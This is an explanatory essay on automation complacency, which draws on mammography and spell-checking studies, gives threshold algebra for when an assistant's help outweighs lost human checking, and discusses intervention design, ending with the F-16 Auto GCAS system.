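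Using the software's silence in this way can be perfectly reasonable. Suppose that a checker flags a share S of real errors of a certain kind and wrongly flags a share F of correct items. When it leaves an item unflagged, the odds that the item is wrong change as follows:

odds after = odds before × (1 − S)/(1 − F).

A writer may think there is an even chance that "affect" should be "effect". If her checker flags 80 per cent of such errors and 5 per cent of correct uses, and it doesn't flag this word, the probability of an error falls from 50 to about 17 per cent. She then has good reason to leave the word alone, although she will sometimes be wrong.

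But if the checker cannot distinguish "affect" from "effect", S and F are equal and she learns nothing from the absence of a flag. The same is true of a simple spell-checker and "role-out". A writer who hesitates over the word and leaves it because it has no red line has trusted the checker too much, but she hasn't been lazy.

Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, distinguish three ways in which a checker can lead someone to miss an error. The person may search less, dismiss something suspicious because the software didn't mark it, or start to require stronger signs before acting on anything unmarked. The third can happen without a deliberate decision. A screening service can recall only so many women, so if the software's marks lead to more recalls, readers have to become stricter about anything unmarked.

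Many false marks can also cause misses, even when users don't trust the software. Examining them takes time and attention away from the rest of the image, and a correct mark surrounded by obviously false ones is easy to dismiss. Alberdi and colleagues report that some of the harmful effects in mammography occurred alongside distrust of the software, which suggests that complacency was not the only cause.

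The readers in the 2004 study also had some reason to rely on the absence of marks. In each set of 60 cases in the earlier trial, the software had left one or two cancers and between six and eleven healthy cases completely unmarked, so between one in twelve and one in four unmarked cases were cancers. In the new set, one in three were. The researchers did not tell the readers that the software would miss more cancers, because they wanted them to behave as before. Of the ten readers who later answered a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion as in the trial. Readers who interpreted a lack of marks as they had learned to in the trial would have missed more cancers even if they tried just as hard.

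### Who loses most, and why?

If people treat the absence of a flag as evidence that their work is correct, it should do the most harm to skilled users on subtle errors. Gadala and colleagues explain that a strong writer notices such an error but hesitates, and the absence of a flag can persuade her to leave it in. A weak writer doesn't notice the error, so the absence of a flag changes nothing for her. Neither writer should be swayed when an error is so obvious that she has no doubt about it.

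The business-letter result fits this prediction, but it would also fit if writers reread less. Suppose that without a checker a strong writer would find four of the five unflagged errors and a weak writer two. If both reread only half of the letter, the strong writer will find about two and the weak writer about one, so the strong writer's score falls further. She still does better than the weak writer, though, whereas the strong writers in the experiment lost their whole advantage. That slightly favours the explanation that writers treat the lack of a flag as evidence that the text is correct, but the strong writers may also have cut back their rereading more than the weak writers did.

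Comparing easy and hard cases is a better test, because someone who stops looking should miss obvious unflagged errors as well as subtle ones. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the British trial's results by reader and by cancer. Using the readings made without the software, they measured a reader's ability as the share of cancers she recalled minus the share of healthy women she recalled, and a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it.

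With the software, the 44 less able readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six most able readers recalled 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 difficult ones (95 per cent confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). So although the trial found no effect on average, there was a small gain for many readers and a larger loss for a few.

This pattern is what we would expect if readers treat the software's silence as evidence, but the support for it is weak. The researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing the results, and the loss comes from only six readers. These six were picked because they did well without the software, and people picked for a good score tend to do less well the next time. Without the software, they recalled 40 per cent of the difficult cancers, while the other readers recalled 29 per cent. If that lead was entirely luck, about 11 points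 of the 14.5-point loss could have occurred without any influence from the software. When Povyakalo and colleagues looked only at cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly, the loss was no longer statistically significant.

A smaller comparison, *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, had similar results. The group of readers with the higher detection rate found 74.3 per cent of cancers without the software and 73.3 per cent with it, while the other group's rate rose from 63.1 to 68.2 per cent. Individual results varied widely. The figures don't separate cancers the software marked from those it didn't, so they show more about who gains from the software than about why some readers do worse with it.

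In the British trial, the software correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones. The able readers may have kept finding the easier cancers because the software had marked them, rather than because the readers felt sure. To separate these explanations, a study would need many easy cancers that the software had missed. The software can also contribute less when it misses the same cancers that readers find difficult. In *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues argue that a tool's average accuracy matters less than whether it catches the errors its users make.

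The 2004 figures allow another rough test. Among cases with no marks, excluding cancers that were probably invisible, readers without the software recalled 54 per cent of the cancers and 12 per cent of the healthy women. Readers with it recalled 33 and 6 per cent. If readers with the software had ignored half of the unmarked cases, both rates would have halved, to 27 and 6 per cent. If they had looked just as carefully but required stronger signs, their d′ would have stayed the same, and with false recalls at 6 per cent they would have recalled about 39 per cent of the cancers. The actual 33 per cent is halfway between the two predictions, and the comparison includes only five cancers, so it can't rule out either.

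Some of the readers' decisions suggest that they treated the absence of prompts as evidence that a case was healthy. Alberdi and colleagues re-examined the British trial, looking at healthy cases about which readers had been unsure without the software. With it, the same readers tended to move towards the correct decision not to recall, but they showed no comparable shift on cancers. If they had merely settled their doubts on a second reading, one would expect them to have become more accurate on both. General reassurance from the software would explain the difference, because it helps with healthy cases but not with cancers. However, the researchers could not rule out chance.

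Other details suggest that readers also looked less, or at least less effectively. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008, *CAD in mammography*) checked which areas readers had noted as worth attention in 2,889 of the trial's reports. Readers were less likely to identify a cancerous area when the software had not marked it. But a missing entry does not prove that a reader never looked, because she might have examined the area, judged it harmless and written nothing.

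The same reports show a problem with counting recalls. About 13.5 per cent of the recalls for the less obvious cancers were prompted by the wrong part of the image. Most studies would count these recalls as successes because the women did have cancer, although the follow-up tests might examine the wrong place.

Looking at the right information does not always prevent a mistake, as Duley and colleagues found with their superimposed display. In *Dedicated computer-aided detection software for automated 3D breast ultrasound*, readers with the software marked 11 malignant growths but still classified them as benign, compared with 5 without it. The software may have led them to examine more growths, so the rise does not show that it made their judgement worse. Lyell and colleagues also cite experiments in which people followed wrong advice after consulting all the information they needed to reject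 it.

The clearest way to separate the two explanations is to record a person's judgement before she sees the checker's output. If she identifies the error and then changes her mind, she can't have failed to look. Lyell and colleagues describe a study in which Goddard and colleagues did this with general practitioners. After seeing incorrect advice, a significant number changed a correct prescribing decision to a wrong one. To test the effect of silence in the same way, researchers would record a reader's suspicion about an area and then show her that the software had left it unmarked. Until someone runs that test on a large scale, "laziness" is a poor name for what the experiments found. Some of the misses probably result from reduced checking, and others from the reasonable but mistaken inference that an unmarked area is normal.

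### How readily should a checker flag?

If misses and false alarms harm different people, the best setting for a checker may depend on who uses it. Many checkers in effect estimate how likely an item is to be wrong and flag it when the estimate passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more errors but produces more false alarms. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* reports this trade-off in AI systems that read mammograms. From the lowest threshold to the highest, the proportion of false positives fell from about 72 to 11 per cent, while that of false negatives rose from 0.02 to 0.12 per cent.

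The right setting is hard to work out in advance. Gadala and colleagues give the example of a collision alarm in a car. A sensitive alarm could help novice drivers, who overlook many dangers. But it would also give more false alarms, and novices may brake hard at ones an experienced driver would ignore. The better choice depends on which effect is larger, and it may change with the weather.

Their spell-checking experiment compared two thresholds for flagging words. In an easy passage with 13 misspellings, the sensitive version flagged all 13 but also 9 correct words. The stricter version flagged 7 misspellings, missed 6, and flagged 3 correct words, so each version made 9 errors. In harder passages, which had 17 misspellings, each version made 12 errors.

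On average, the threshold made little difference. Participants left 6.8 errors in an easy passage with the sensitive version and 7.5 with the stricter one, and about 12 in a hard passage with either. But the effect again varied with editing skill. On easy passages, the better editors left 30 per cent fewer errors with the sensitive version, while the weaker editors did better with the stricter one. On hard passages, the weaker editors did better with the sensitive version, and the better editors did about equally well with both.

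There is fairly good evidence that the best threshold depends on the combination of ability and difficulty, since three of the four statistical tests supported this and the fourth narrowly failed to. Only one test in eight supported an effect of ability by itself, so the evidence for that is weak. The 30 per cent figure comes from the most favourable comparison, and the researchers identified the better editors by their results on the same passages. Nobody edited without a checker, so the experiment cannot show whether the stricter version's misses made the better editors perform worse than they would have alone.

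Letting people choose their own setting may not reduce errors, because the participants were poor judges of what helped them. Of the 47 participants, 35 preferred one version, but they were not significantly more likely to prefer the one with which they had made fewer errors. Better spellers were no better at choosing than weaker ones, and neither were the people for whom the choice made the most difference. Gadala and colleagues cite an earlier study by Lehto and colleagues in which people who could adjust a warning threshold moved it in the wrong direction about 30 per cent of the time.

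## When does the help outweigh the lost checking?

Even if an operator checks less, fewer errors get through overall when the assistant catches more errors than she misses by checking less. The following algebra uses invented numbers to illustrate where the two are equal.

Suppose that a writer working alone makes e₀ errors and catches a share v₀ of them by rereading. The number left in her report is

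e₀(1 − v₀).

With a checker, she makes e₁ errors. The checker catches a share s of them, and she finds a share v₁ of those it misses. Its false alarms also lead her to introduce f new errors. The number left is now

e₁(1 − s)(1 − v₁) + f.

If she makes as many errors as before (e₁ = e₀) and introduces no new ones (f = 0), the checker reduces the total when

s > (v₀ − v₁)/(1 − v₁).

Say someone catches 80 per cent of her errors when working alone but, with an automated checker, only 30 per cent of the errors it misses. For her to leave fewer errors than she would alone, the checker has to catch more than (0.8 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 71 per cent, of them. Out of 100 errors, she would leave 20 when working alone. If the checker catches 60, she finds 12 of the other 40 and leaves 28, which is worse than working alone. If it catches 80, she finds 6 of the other 20 and leaves 14.

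The threshold is never higher than v₀, and it reaches v₀ only if she stops rereading altogether. On these assumptions, a checker that catches more errors than she would have caught alone reduces the total number of errors even if she stops rereading, and one that catches fewer can still help if she continues to reread.

False alarms raise the share of errors the checker must catch. If they lead her to spoil five correct words for every 100 errors she makes, that share rises from 71 per cent to about 79. If they lead her to spoil 20, no checker is good enough, because she would have left only 20 errors on her own.

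She may also ignore flags that are right. If she acts on a share a of the correct flags, the threshold becomes

(v₀ − v₁)/(a − v₁).

When she acts on 90 per cent of them, the checker has to catch 83 per cent of her errors. When she acts on 80 per cent or fewer, even a perfect checker leaves her no better off, because she would have caught 80 per cent without it.

People check less when an assistant is more reliable, so v₁ also tends to fall as s rises. Raising the share caught from 80 to 90 per cent halves the number of misses, so the writer loses the whole gain only if the share of misses she overlooks doubles. In the example she already overlooks 70 per cent, so that share can't double. A more careful writer who overlooked only 10 per cent would lose the whole gain if that rose to 20 per cent.

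### Fewer errors, more harm

These sums give every error equal weight. But typing "now" for "not" in "the board has not approved the sale" is a worse error than misspelling "receive", and a simple spell-checker catches only the misspelling.

Suppose an operator makes 1,000 errors. If missed, 50 of them are severe enough to cause 10 units of harm each, and the other 950 cause 1 unit each. Working alone, she catches 80 per cent of both kinds, which leaves 10 severe errors and 190 minor ones, or 290 units of harm. She then gets an assistant that catches every minor error but no severe ones. It catches 95 per cent of all errors, far more than the 71 per cent needed to reduce the number that remain. But she now catches only 30 per cent of the errors it misses, so 35 severe errors remain and cause 350 units of harm. The total harm is about a fifth higher than when she worked alone, even though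 the number of remaining errors has fallen from 200 to 35.

With these numbers, the assistant increases total harm whenever a severe error is more than 7.6 times as harmful as a minor one. The example is extreme, because an assistant that caught nine of the 50 severe errors would bring total harm back below 290. The result also depends on the operator checking less for every kind of error. If she kept looking for severe errors as carefully as before, 10 would remain, total harm would be 100, and the assistant would be well worth having.

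Real assistants are unlikely to divide errors this neatly, but we have no reason to expect the errors easiest to catch automatically to be the most harmful. To judge whether an assistant does more good than harm, someone has to estimate its catch rate for each kind of error, rather than a single overall rate, and decide how much each kind matters.

### The search for a cut-off

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined published experiments to estimate how reliable an automated aid for diagnosing problems must be before it helps. They put the cut-off near 70 per cent, with a wide margin of error. Below it, people tended to do worse with the aid than without it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* cites their work for a threshold of around 75 per cent and adds that people may keep depending on an aid below that level, even when they would do better to ignore it.

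The 70 per cent cut-off is close to the 71 per cent in the example above only by coincidence. The 71 per cent depends entirely on the values chosen for v₀ and v₁, and it is a share of errors caught rather than a level of reliability.

The difference matters a great deal when errors are rare. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* equates its 75 per cent reliability threshold with a d′ of 1.35, which fits an aid that flags 75 per cent of real problems and wrongly flags 25 per cent of everything else. In a text of 10,000 words with 50 misspellings, a checker like that would flag about 38 of the misspellings and nearly 2,500 correct words. Nobody would use it, even though it meets the threshold. A threshold like this can make sense only where problems are fairly common.

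Even a single system's reliability may be hard to measure. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, commissioned a technical note on software that warns air traffic controllers when aircraft are on course to come too close together. According to the note, the software's accuracy is very high or very low depending on the method of analysis. The regulator's analysts therefore needed both a criterion for acceptable accuracy and an agreed way of counting.

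Putting the results of earlier experiments into the formula gives very different thresholds. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, students without alerts caught about half of the dangerous medicines, so there was a lot of room for improvement. With alerts, they caught 22 per cent of those the software missed and acted on 92 per cent of its correct alerts. Software that caught more than about 41 per cent of dangerous medicines would therefore have reduced the number they prescribed. In Skitka's flight simulation, unaided participants noticed 97 per cent of the events used to test omissions. Participants with the aid noticed 59 per cent of those it failed to announce, so the aid would have needed to announce about 93 per cent of events for them to do as well as unaided participants.

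Both figures are rough, because the prescribing cases combined misses with false alerts and the flight simulation counted any response as noticing. The 41 per cent also leaves out the safe medicines that students withheld. The gap between 41 and 93 per cent is still much too wide for one cut-off to suit both tasks. The assistant has to be good relative to the person it helps, and the students left far more errors for it to catch.

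A designer therefore needs to measure v₁ with people using the assistant, because testing the software alone can't reveal it. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports a similar argument from researchers about hospitals and aircraft. They want organisations to evaluate people and algorithms together, and to include mediocre and poor algorithms in the tests. Testing staff only with an assistant at its best reveals little about what they do when it fails.

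### Routine gains and losses at failure

The model so far covers an assistant that keeps working but misses some cases. An assistant can also stop working, leaving the operator to do by hand a task she may not have done for some time. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation. The degree is higher when the automation takes over more of a step or continues to later steps. For example, a medical system might only flag abnormal symptoms, or it might also diagnose the illness, recommend a treatment and carry it out.

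With more automation, performance generally improved while the system worked and got worse when it broke down. The rank correlation between the degree of automation and performance averaged 0.51 in routine operation and −0.34 after a breakdown. (A rank correlation of 1 means that performance always rose with automation, and −1 that it always fell.) People also tended to understand the situation less well with more automation, but this result was weaker and inconsistent across studies.

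The trade-off was sharpest between systems that help people understand a situation and systems that also choose what to do about it. In the six experiments that compared the two, the correlations were 0.68 in routine operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. One explanation is that people who still have to choose an action understand the situation well enough to take over. But the researchers found this contrast by searching their data for patterns, and the second figure comes from six studies at most.

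These correlations show that a trade-off exists, but not whether automation is worth using. They are based on how conditions ranked within each experiment, so a small but consistent gain can produce a higher correlation than a large gain that appears only sometimes. Whether automation is worth using also depends on how often it fails. If it saves a minute on each routine case and adds 200 minutes whenever it breaks down, it saves time overall as long as it breaks down less than about once in 200 cases. Automation can therefore have a large overall benefit despite a strong negative correlation after breakdowns, if breakdowns are rare and survivable.

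It is also unclear how far these results apply outside the laboratory. Only three of the 18 experiments tested experts, in realistic simulations of work such as flying and air traffic control. Jamieson and Skraaning consider Onnasch and colleagues' selection of studies reasonable, but they have reservations about using experimental data to predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways, so designers should develop principles by observing such systems instead of deducing them from general results. If they are right, a designer can use the figures from these experiments to decide what to look for in a control room, but not to predict how large the effect will be there.

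### Better than the person, or better than the machine?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people alone, an AI system alone and the two together performed. The paper expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

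People with AI did better than people alone, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person with AI would outperform about 74 per cent of people without it. But the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone, by an average of 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54, although it still did better than the people.

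Two of the experiments they describe may explain this. Both used the same design, and in both the AI was right 73 per cent of the time.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, and the figures support this. If participants had followed the AI on a random 78 per cent of the reviews and their own judgement on the rest, they would have scored the same 69 per cent that they did, so they may have had no ability to tell good advice from bad. On the birds, any random mixture of the AI's answers and their own would have scored between 73 and 81 per cent, but participants scored 90 per cent. They must have corrected the AI on at least 17 of every 27 images it got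 wrong.

Comparing people who have an assistant with people working alone shows whether the assistant is worth having, and on average it was. Comparing them with the AI alone shows whether the person is worth keeping. That decision doesn't arise for many checkers, because a spell-checker, for example, can't write the report. Vaccaro and colleagues included only tasks that the AI and the person could each do alone, so a writer with a spell-checker falls outside their analysis. They also measured overall performance, which can rise even when people catch fewer of the AI's errors and may not give severe errors extra weight. The results varied greatly between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular system.

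A 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey examines why highly reliable decision support often leads to suboptimal performance. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, which cites that paper, describes people performing worse than the system they are using in baggage screening, face matching and medical diagnosis. It suggests that this happens because people who are responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, underestimate how good the system is, and trust human judgement more than a machine's.

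These reasons are hypotheses. They can be consistent with the experiments in which people followed a machine's wrong instructions, because someone who can't tell good advice from bad will reject some good advice and accept some bad advice. In the formula, rejecting good advice lowers a, and relying on the assistant's silence lowers v₁. Both changes raise the threshold. Asking people to trust the assistant more may raise a but also lower v₁.

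Rejecting good advice can make a person less accurate than she would be without it. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) describes a hypothetical person who is right 60 per cent of the time and gets an aid that is right 70 per cent of the time. Depending on how she uses the aid, her accuracy can fall to 55 per cent. In the example, accuracy rises linearly with her chance of accepting the aid's advice, so the drop comes from accepting too little of it.

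Trusting a weak aid too much is more dangerous than trusting it too little. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) models how much a flag, or its absence, should change the amount of evidence a person requires before reporting a problem. Her performance approaches what she would achieve alone if she adjusts too little, and the aid's if she adjusts too much. Too much trust in a weak aid can therefore leave her worse off than having no aid, while too little loses only the help it could have given. When person and aid are about equally good, misplaced trust does much less damage, because she loses little by falling back to the level of either one.

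The comparison that matters depends on what the person is there to do. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish three increasingly demanding aims for human oversight of an AI system. The person may only have to take over when the system fails, may have to detect its errors and decide whether to override it, or may be expected to do better with the system than either could alone. A hospital that keeps a doctor to take over during breakdowns need not expect her to improve on the system's routine decisions. If she overrides them anyway, she may add errors of her own, a risk Gaube and colleagues also raise.

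### When people take more risks

The simple threshold assumes that people make as many errors with the assistant as without it, but they may make more. A writer who knows that the checker will fix her spelling may type faster and more carelessly. Road-safety researchers call this *risk compensation* or *behavioural adaptation*. It increases the number of errors people make, so that e₁ is greater than e₀, whereas complacency lowers the share of errors they find.

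A good assistant can reduce errors overall even if people check their work much less. In the earlier example, a checker that catches 80 per cent of errors leaves 14 of every 100, compared with 20 without it. The writer would have to make 43 per cent more errors to lose the benefit. With a checker that catches 90 per cent, she would have to make nearly three times as many. Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Belgian road-safety research centre, considers the similar case of airbags that cut the risk of injury in an accident by 25 per cent. Deaths need not fall by 25 per cent, because drivers may respond by driving faster or more recklessly. If the risk of death in each accident also fell by a quarter, accidents would have to become a third more common to cancel the gain.

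*Risk homeostasis theory* is the strongest version of the idea that people cancel out the benefit of safety devices. It holds that drivers adjust their behaviour to keep risk near a level they accept, so a device that doesn't change that level can't reduce accidents in the long run. Aschenbrenner and Biehl, in *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, tested this prediction on anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard. The brakes had performed well in trials but were not yet widespread.

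In the best-known part of this research, taxi drivers in Munich were assigned at random to cars with or without anti-lock brakes, because more cautious drivers might otherwise have chosen the safer cars. One analysis of past accidents had predicted that fitting anti-lock brakes to every car in Germany would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15 per cent. In Munich, the cars with the brakes had no fewer accidents overall, though later accounts differ on whether they had about the same number or slightly more.

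This is what the theory predicts, but the accident totals alone don't show that drivers took more risks. The two groups had different types of crash, so the brakes may have prevented some kinds while drivers had more of others. Drivers could have had more of those because they drove faster or braked later, or because the brakes didn't help in certain situations. Some drivers may also have been unable to use the brakes properly. Another study found that older men and women had more accidents in cars with anti-lock brakes, even when they knew about the system. One proposed explanation was that younger men are better able to press the pedal as hard as the brakes require. If so, these accidents have little to do with drivers' willingness to take risks, and the remedy is a better pedal.

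The general evidence also gives little reason to expect people to cancel a safety gain exactly. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), another study of taxi drivers, summarises earlier research as showing that adaptation may offset the intended effect partly or completely, and adds that researchers knew little about which features of a safety measure provoke it. People who do adapt may also gain something that accident and error counts leave out. A driver who uses better brakes to drive faster arrives earlier, and a writer who types carelessly finishes sooner.

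When an assistant catches only some errors, the harm from carelessness depends on which errors become more common. If careless typing doubles the misspellings that the checker always catches, the writer loses only the time it takes to correct them. But if she also types "now" for "not" twice as often, the checker misses those errors and the harm from them doubles, even if she rereads as carefully as before.

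The checking experiments described earlier could not detect any of this, because the researchers planted the errors in the business letter, the lists of medicines and the set of mammograms, so e₁ equalled e₀ by design. To measure risk compensation, they would have to let people produce their own work, with and without an assistant, and count the errors before the assistant corrected any.

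## Should the assistant correct a mistake, warn of it, or guide the person through each step?

The calculations so far treat catching an error as a single event. But a checker that finds "recieve" can change it without telling the writer, change it and mark the change, suggest "receive" for her to accept, or only underline the word. Some of these responses may weaken her own checking more than others, and some may do more harm to the text when the checker is wrong.

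### Six ways to intervene

| Intervention | Example | If the person does nothing | What she still has to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the error impossible | A machine that won't start with its guard open | The error can't happen | Dangers that the block doesn't cover |
| Correct silently | A phone that turns "teh" into "the" | The assistant's version stands | Wrong corrections, which carry no mark |
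| Correct and say so | The same change, highlighted, with an undo button | The assistant's version stands | Whether the highlighted change is right |
| Suggest | A box offering "receive" | Her version stands | Whether the suggestion is right |
| Warn | A red line under "recieve" | Her version stands | What is wrong and how to fix it |
| Guide each step | "Now enter the payment date" | The work stops | Whether the instruction fits the case |

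The first five leave more and more to the person. Step-by-step guidance fits this order less well, because the person still performs every action but no longer decides what to do. It belongs at the end of the scale if we rank by how many actions are left to the person, but much nearer the beginning if we rank by how many decisions are.

An interlock requires no attention, so the operator can stop thinking about the error it prevents. This is harmless as long as the interlock works and she knows exactly what it covers. For example, a guard switch may stop a saw from starting while the guard is open but not protect her from a blade that is still slowing down when she opens the guard.

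Silent correction doesn't interrupt a writer, but it hides information from her. If her phone makes forty corrections a day, she sees clean text and can't tell how many slips she made or how many of the corrections were wrong. If the phone changes the surname "Haris" to "Harris", the text contains an error she didn't type. She may remember typing the name correctly, which gives her less reason to look at it again.

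Highlighting a correction draws people's attention back to what changed. Each highlight takes a moment to check, and people may stop looking at the highlights if the corrections are nearly always right.

A suggestion looks much like a highlighted correction, but the correction is already in the text. A writer who ignores highlighted corrections therefore leaves the assistant's errors in place, while one who ignores suggestions leaves her own. For someone who will probably ignore both, the better default depends on whether the assistant's changes do more good than harm.

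A warning leaves more of the work to the writer. She has to read the sentence, find the fault and think of a remedy, and she may notice something else as she does so. With a suggestion, she only has to accept or refuse one answer, and she may accept a wrong one, like "regressions" in the business letter. But a warning alone doesn't much help a writer who doesn't know how to spell "receive".

A person guided through each step attends to the instructions and to carrying them out. If all goes well, she makes no errors, so she gets no practice in spotting them.

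### When is an intervention worth making?

An assistant is rarely certain that something is wrong. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) worked out a rule for software that has to act on a guess. His example was LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's Outlook e-mail program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from its text the probability that she would want to check her calendar or arrange a meeting. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked her, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for her to edit.

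The user either has the goal or doesn't, and the software either acts or waits, so there are four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each a utility, u, between 0 and 1. If p is the probability that she has the goal, the expected utility of acting is

p × u(act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(act, no goal),

and the expected utility of waiting is

p × u(wait, goal) + (1 − p) × u(wait, no goal).

The two are equal at a threshold that Horvitz calls p*. Above it the software should act, and below it the software should wait.

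Horvitz was writing about goals, but the same reasoning works for errors if "goal" becomes "there is an error here". Let CF be the cost of a false correction, which is u(wait, no error) − u(act, no error). Let CM be the cost of leaving an error uncorrected, which is u(act, error) − u(wait, error). Setting the two expected utilities equal gives

p* = CF/(CF + CM).

If an uncorrected error is nine times as bad as a false correction, the assistant should intervene whenever the probability of an error is above 0.1, even though about nine in ten interventions just above that threshold will be false alarms.

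The rule considers each intervention separately. Horvitz wants designers to count the cost of distracting the user, but his formula has no separate term for what an intervention does to her checking afterwards. A simple way to include it, purely as an illustration, is to charge a fixed vigilance cost k for every intervention, whether right or wrong. Intervening then pays when

p × CM > (1 − p) × CF + k,

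which gives a threshold of

(CF + k)/(CF + CM).

With CF = 1, CM = 9 and k = 1, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.2.

The extra penalty matters most for trivial errors. With the same CF and k, it raises the threshold only from 0.01 to 0.02 for an error with CM = 99, but from 0.5 to 1 for an error with CM = 1, so the assistant should never mention the trivial error.

The earlier example of the writer who checks less gives a rough idea of how large k might be. When the checker caught 80 of every 100 errors, she found 6 of the other 20, compared with the 16 she would have found at her old rate. If CM is 9, the ten extra errors come to 90 units, or about 1.1 for each of the checker's 80 interventions. If the checker caught 95 errors and she still found 30 per cent of the rest, the figure would be about 0.24. Lost vigilance does less harm when the assistant is very good, because there are fewer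 errors left for the person to overlook.

A fixed k is still crude because it spreads the lost checking evenly over all interventions, when withholding one flag probably wouldn't bring back any of the writer's attention. For some interventions, k may even be negative, since a warning that makes her reread a whole paragraph improves her checking, at least for that paragraph. Withholding flags also leaves real errors in the text, so it helps only if she resumes looking for them or they were hardly worth fixing.

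The kind of intervention matters as well as the threshold. When LookOut couldn't find a definite day and time in a message, it showed the user the most likely week and let her do the rest. Horvitz recommends doing less, but doing it correctly, as a general principle. By the same principle, when a checker can detect that a word is wrong but can't determine what the writer meant, it should underline the word and leave the replacement to her.

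Asking is another option, with a penalty d for bothering the user. If she always answers correctly and we ignore k, asking is better than doing nothing when p is above d/CM, and better than correcting when p is below 1 − d/CF. With CF = 1, CM = 9 and d = 0.3, the assistant should ask whenever the probability of an error is between about 0.03 and 0.7. This very wide range depends on her answers being right. If she clicks "yes" without reading, asking is no safer than correcting, and it wastes her time.

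A single threshold does not account for the evidence behind a probability. *Vision* (2026), discussing assistants that act without being asked, points out that the same probability can rest on very different evidence. A home assistant might adjust the lights itself if it has often seen the person do so in the same situation, but only suggest the change the first time the situation comes up. For a spell-checker, this could mean replacing a typing slip that the writer has corrected a dozen times herself, but only underlining a word that other people often get wrong. *Vision* also adds two options to the six above, continuing to observe and choosing an action that is easy to reverse.

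*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) weighs the harms of interruption, questions, undoing wrong actions and lost privacy against the benefit to the task and to long-term outcomes that the user endorses. It treats acceptance and trust as evidence to interpret, and warns against automatically maximising them. This is sensible, because an assistant could get a high acceptance rate by teaching people to accept everything. The paper also sets limits that no expected benefit can override. The assistant may ask for authorisation to act on the outside world but may not act without it, and the probability of a severe loss must stay below a fixed level. Under such limits, software might be allowed to correct the spelling of a drug's name but not the dose, even if its changes to doses did more good than harm on average.

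Designers could let users set the threshold. *The Lumiere Project* (2013), an account of the research behind Microsoft's Office Assistant, describes automatic help governed by a probability the user specifies. This respects users' preferences, but the participants in Gadala and colleagues' experiment were poor judges of which setting helped them.

### When there is no time to ask

If a LookOut user didn't answer a question, the software waited for a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. The delay did almost no harm. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) points out that Horvitz's approach would need to change where delays are harmful. In the example above, the range in which asking is best shrinks as d rises, and vanishes when d reaches 0.9. If d starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.3 with each second of waiting, it reaches 0.9 after two seconds, and the assistant should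 then stop considering questions.

A warning has to come earlier than an automatic correction, because the person needs time to respond. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h towards a stationary obstacle and can slow by 8 metres per second every second. It needs about 48 metres to stop, so an automatic brake can wait until the car is about 1.7 seconds from the obstacle. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, a warning has to come when the car is about 3.2 seconds away.

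A system that warns 3.2 seconds before a predicted collision will raise more false alarms than one that waits and brakes at 1.7 seconds. In the extra second and a half, many attentive drivers would have braked anyway, or the obstacle might have moved. The designer can reduce false alarms by warning later, but then the warning may be too late to help.

#### A fighter aircraft that pulls up by itself

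The US Air Force faced this choice with pilots who flew working aircraft into the ground. Some had lost their sense of direction, and others had blacked out in a hard turn. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain why earlier systems, which mostly gave warnings, had not solved the problem. These systems were prone to false alarms, which made pilots trust them less. A pilot who had passed out couldn't respond to a warning, and a conscious pilot might not recognise it or might carry out the escape manoeuvre badly.

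The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of an F-16 when a collision with the ground is imminent. It levels the wings, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and returns control to the pilot once the danger is over. Its designers ranked three principles: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collision. Ranking the system's main purpose last makes sense because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, and they would probably leave it off much of the time if it kept interfering.

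To find out what pilots would regard as interference, the developers had them fly towards terrain in various conditions and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which helped show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. From this, the developers identified the latest moment at which an automatic recovery would still annoy a pilot. The *nuisance budget* is the time between that moment and the last one at which the aircraft could still clear the ground, and Auto GCAS has to act within it.

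The developers used the available time to raise p in the threshold rule. By the time Auto GCAS acts, a pilot who was in control of the aircraft would almost certainly have pulled up already, so a correction is very unlikely to be false. The late timing should also keep k low, because a pilot who leaves all her recoveries to the system will repeatedly come closer to the ground than she finds comfortable, which gives her a reason to stay vigilant.

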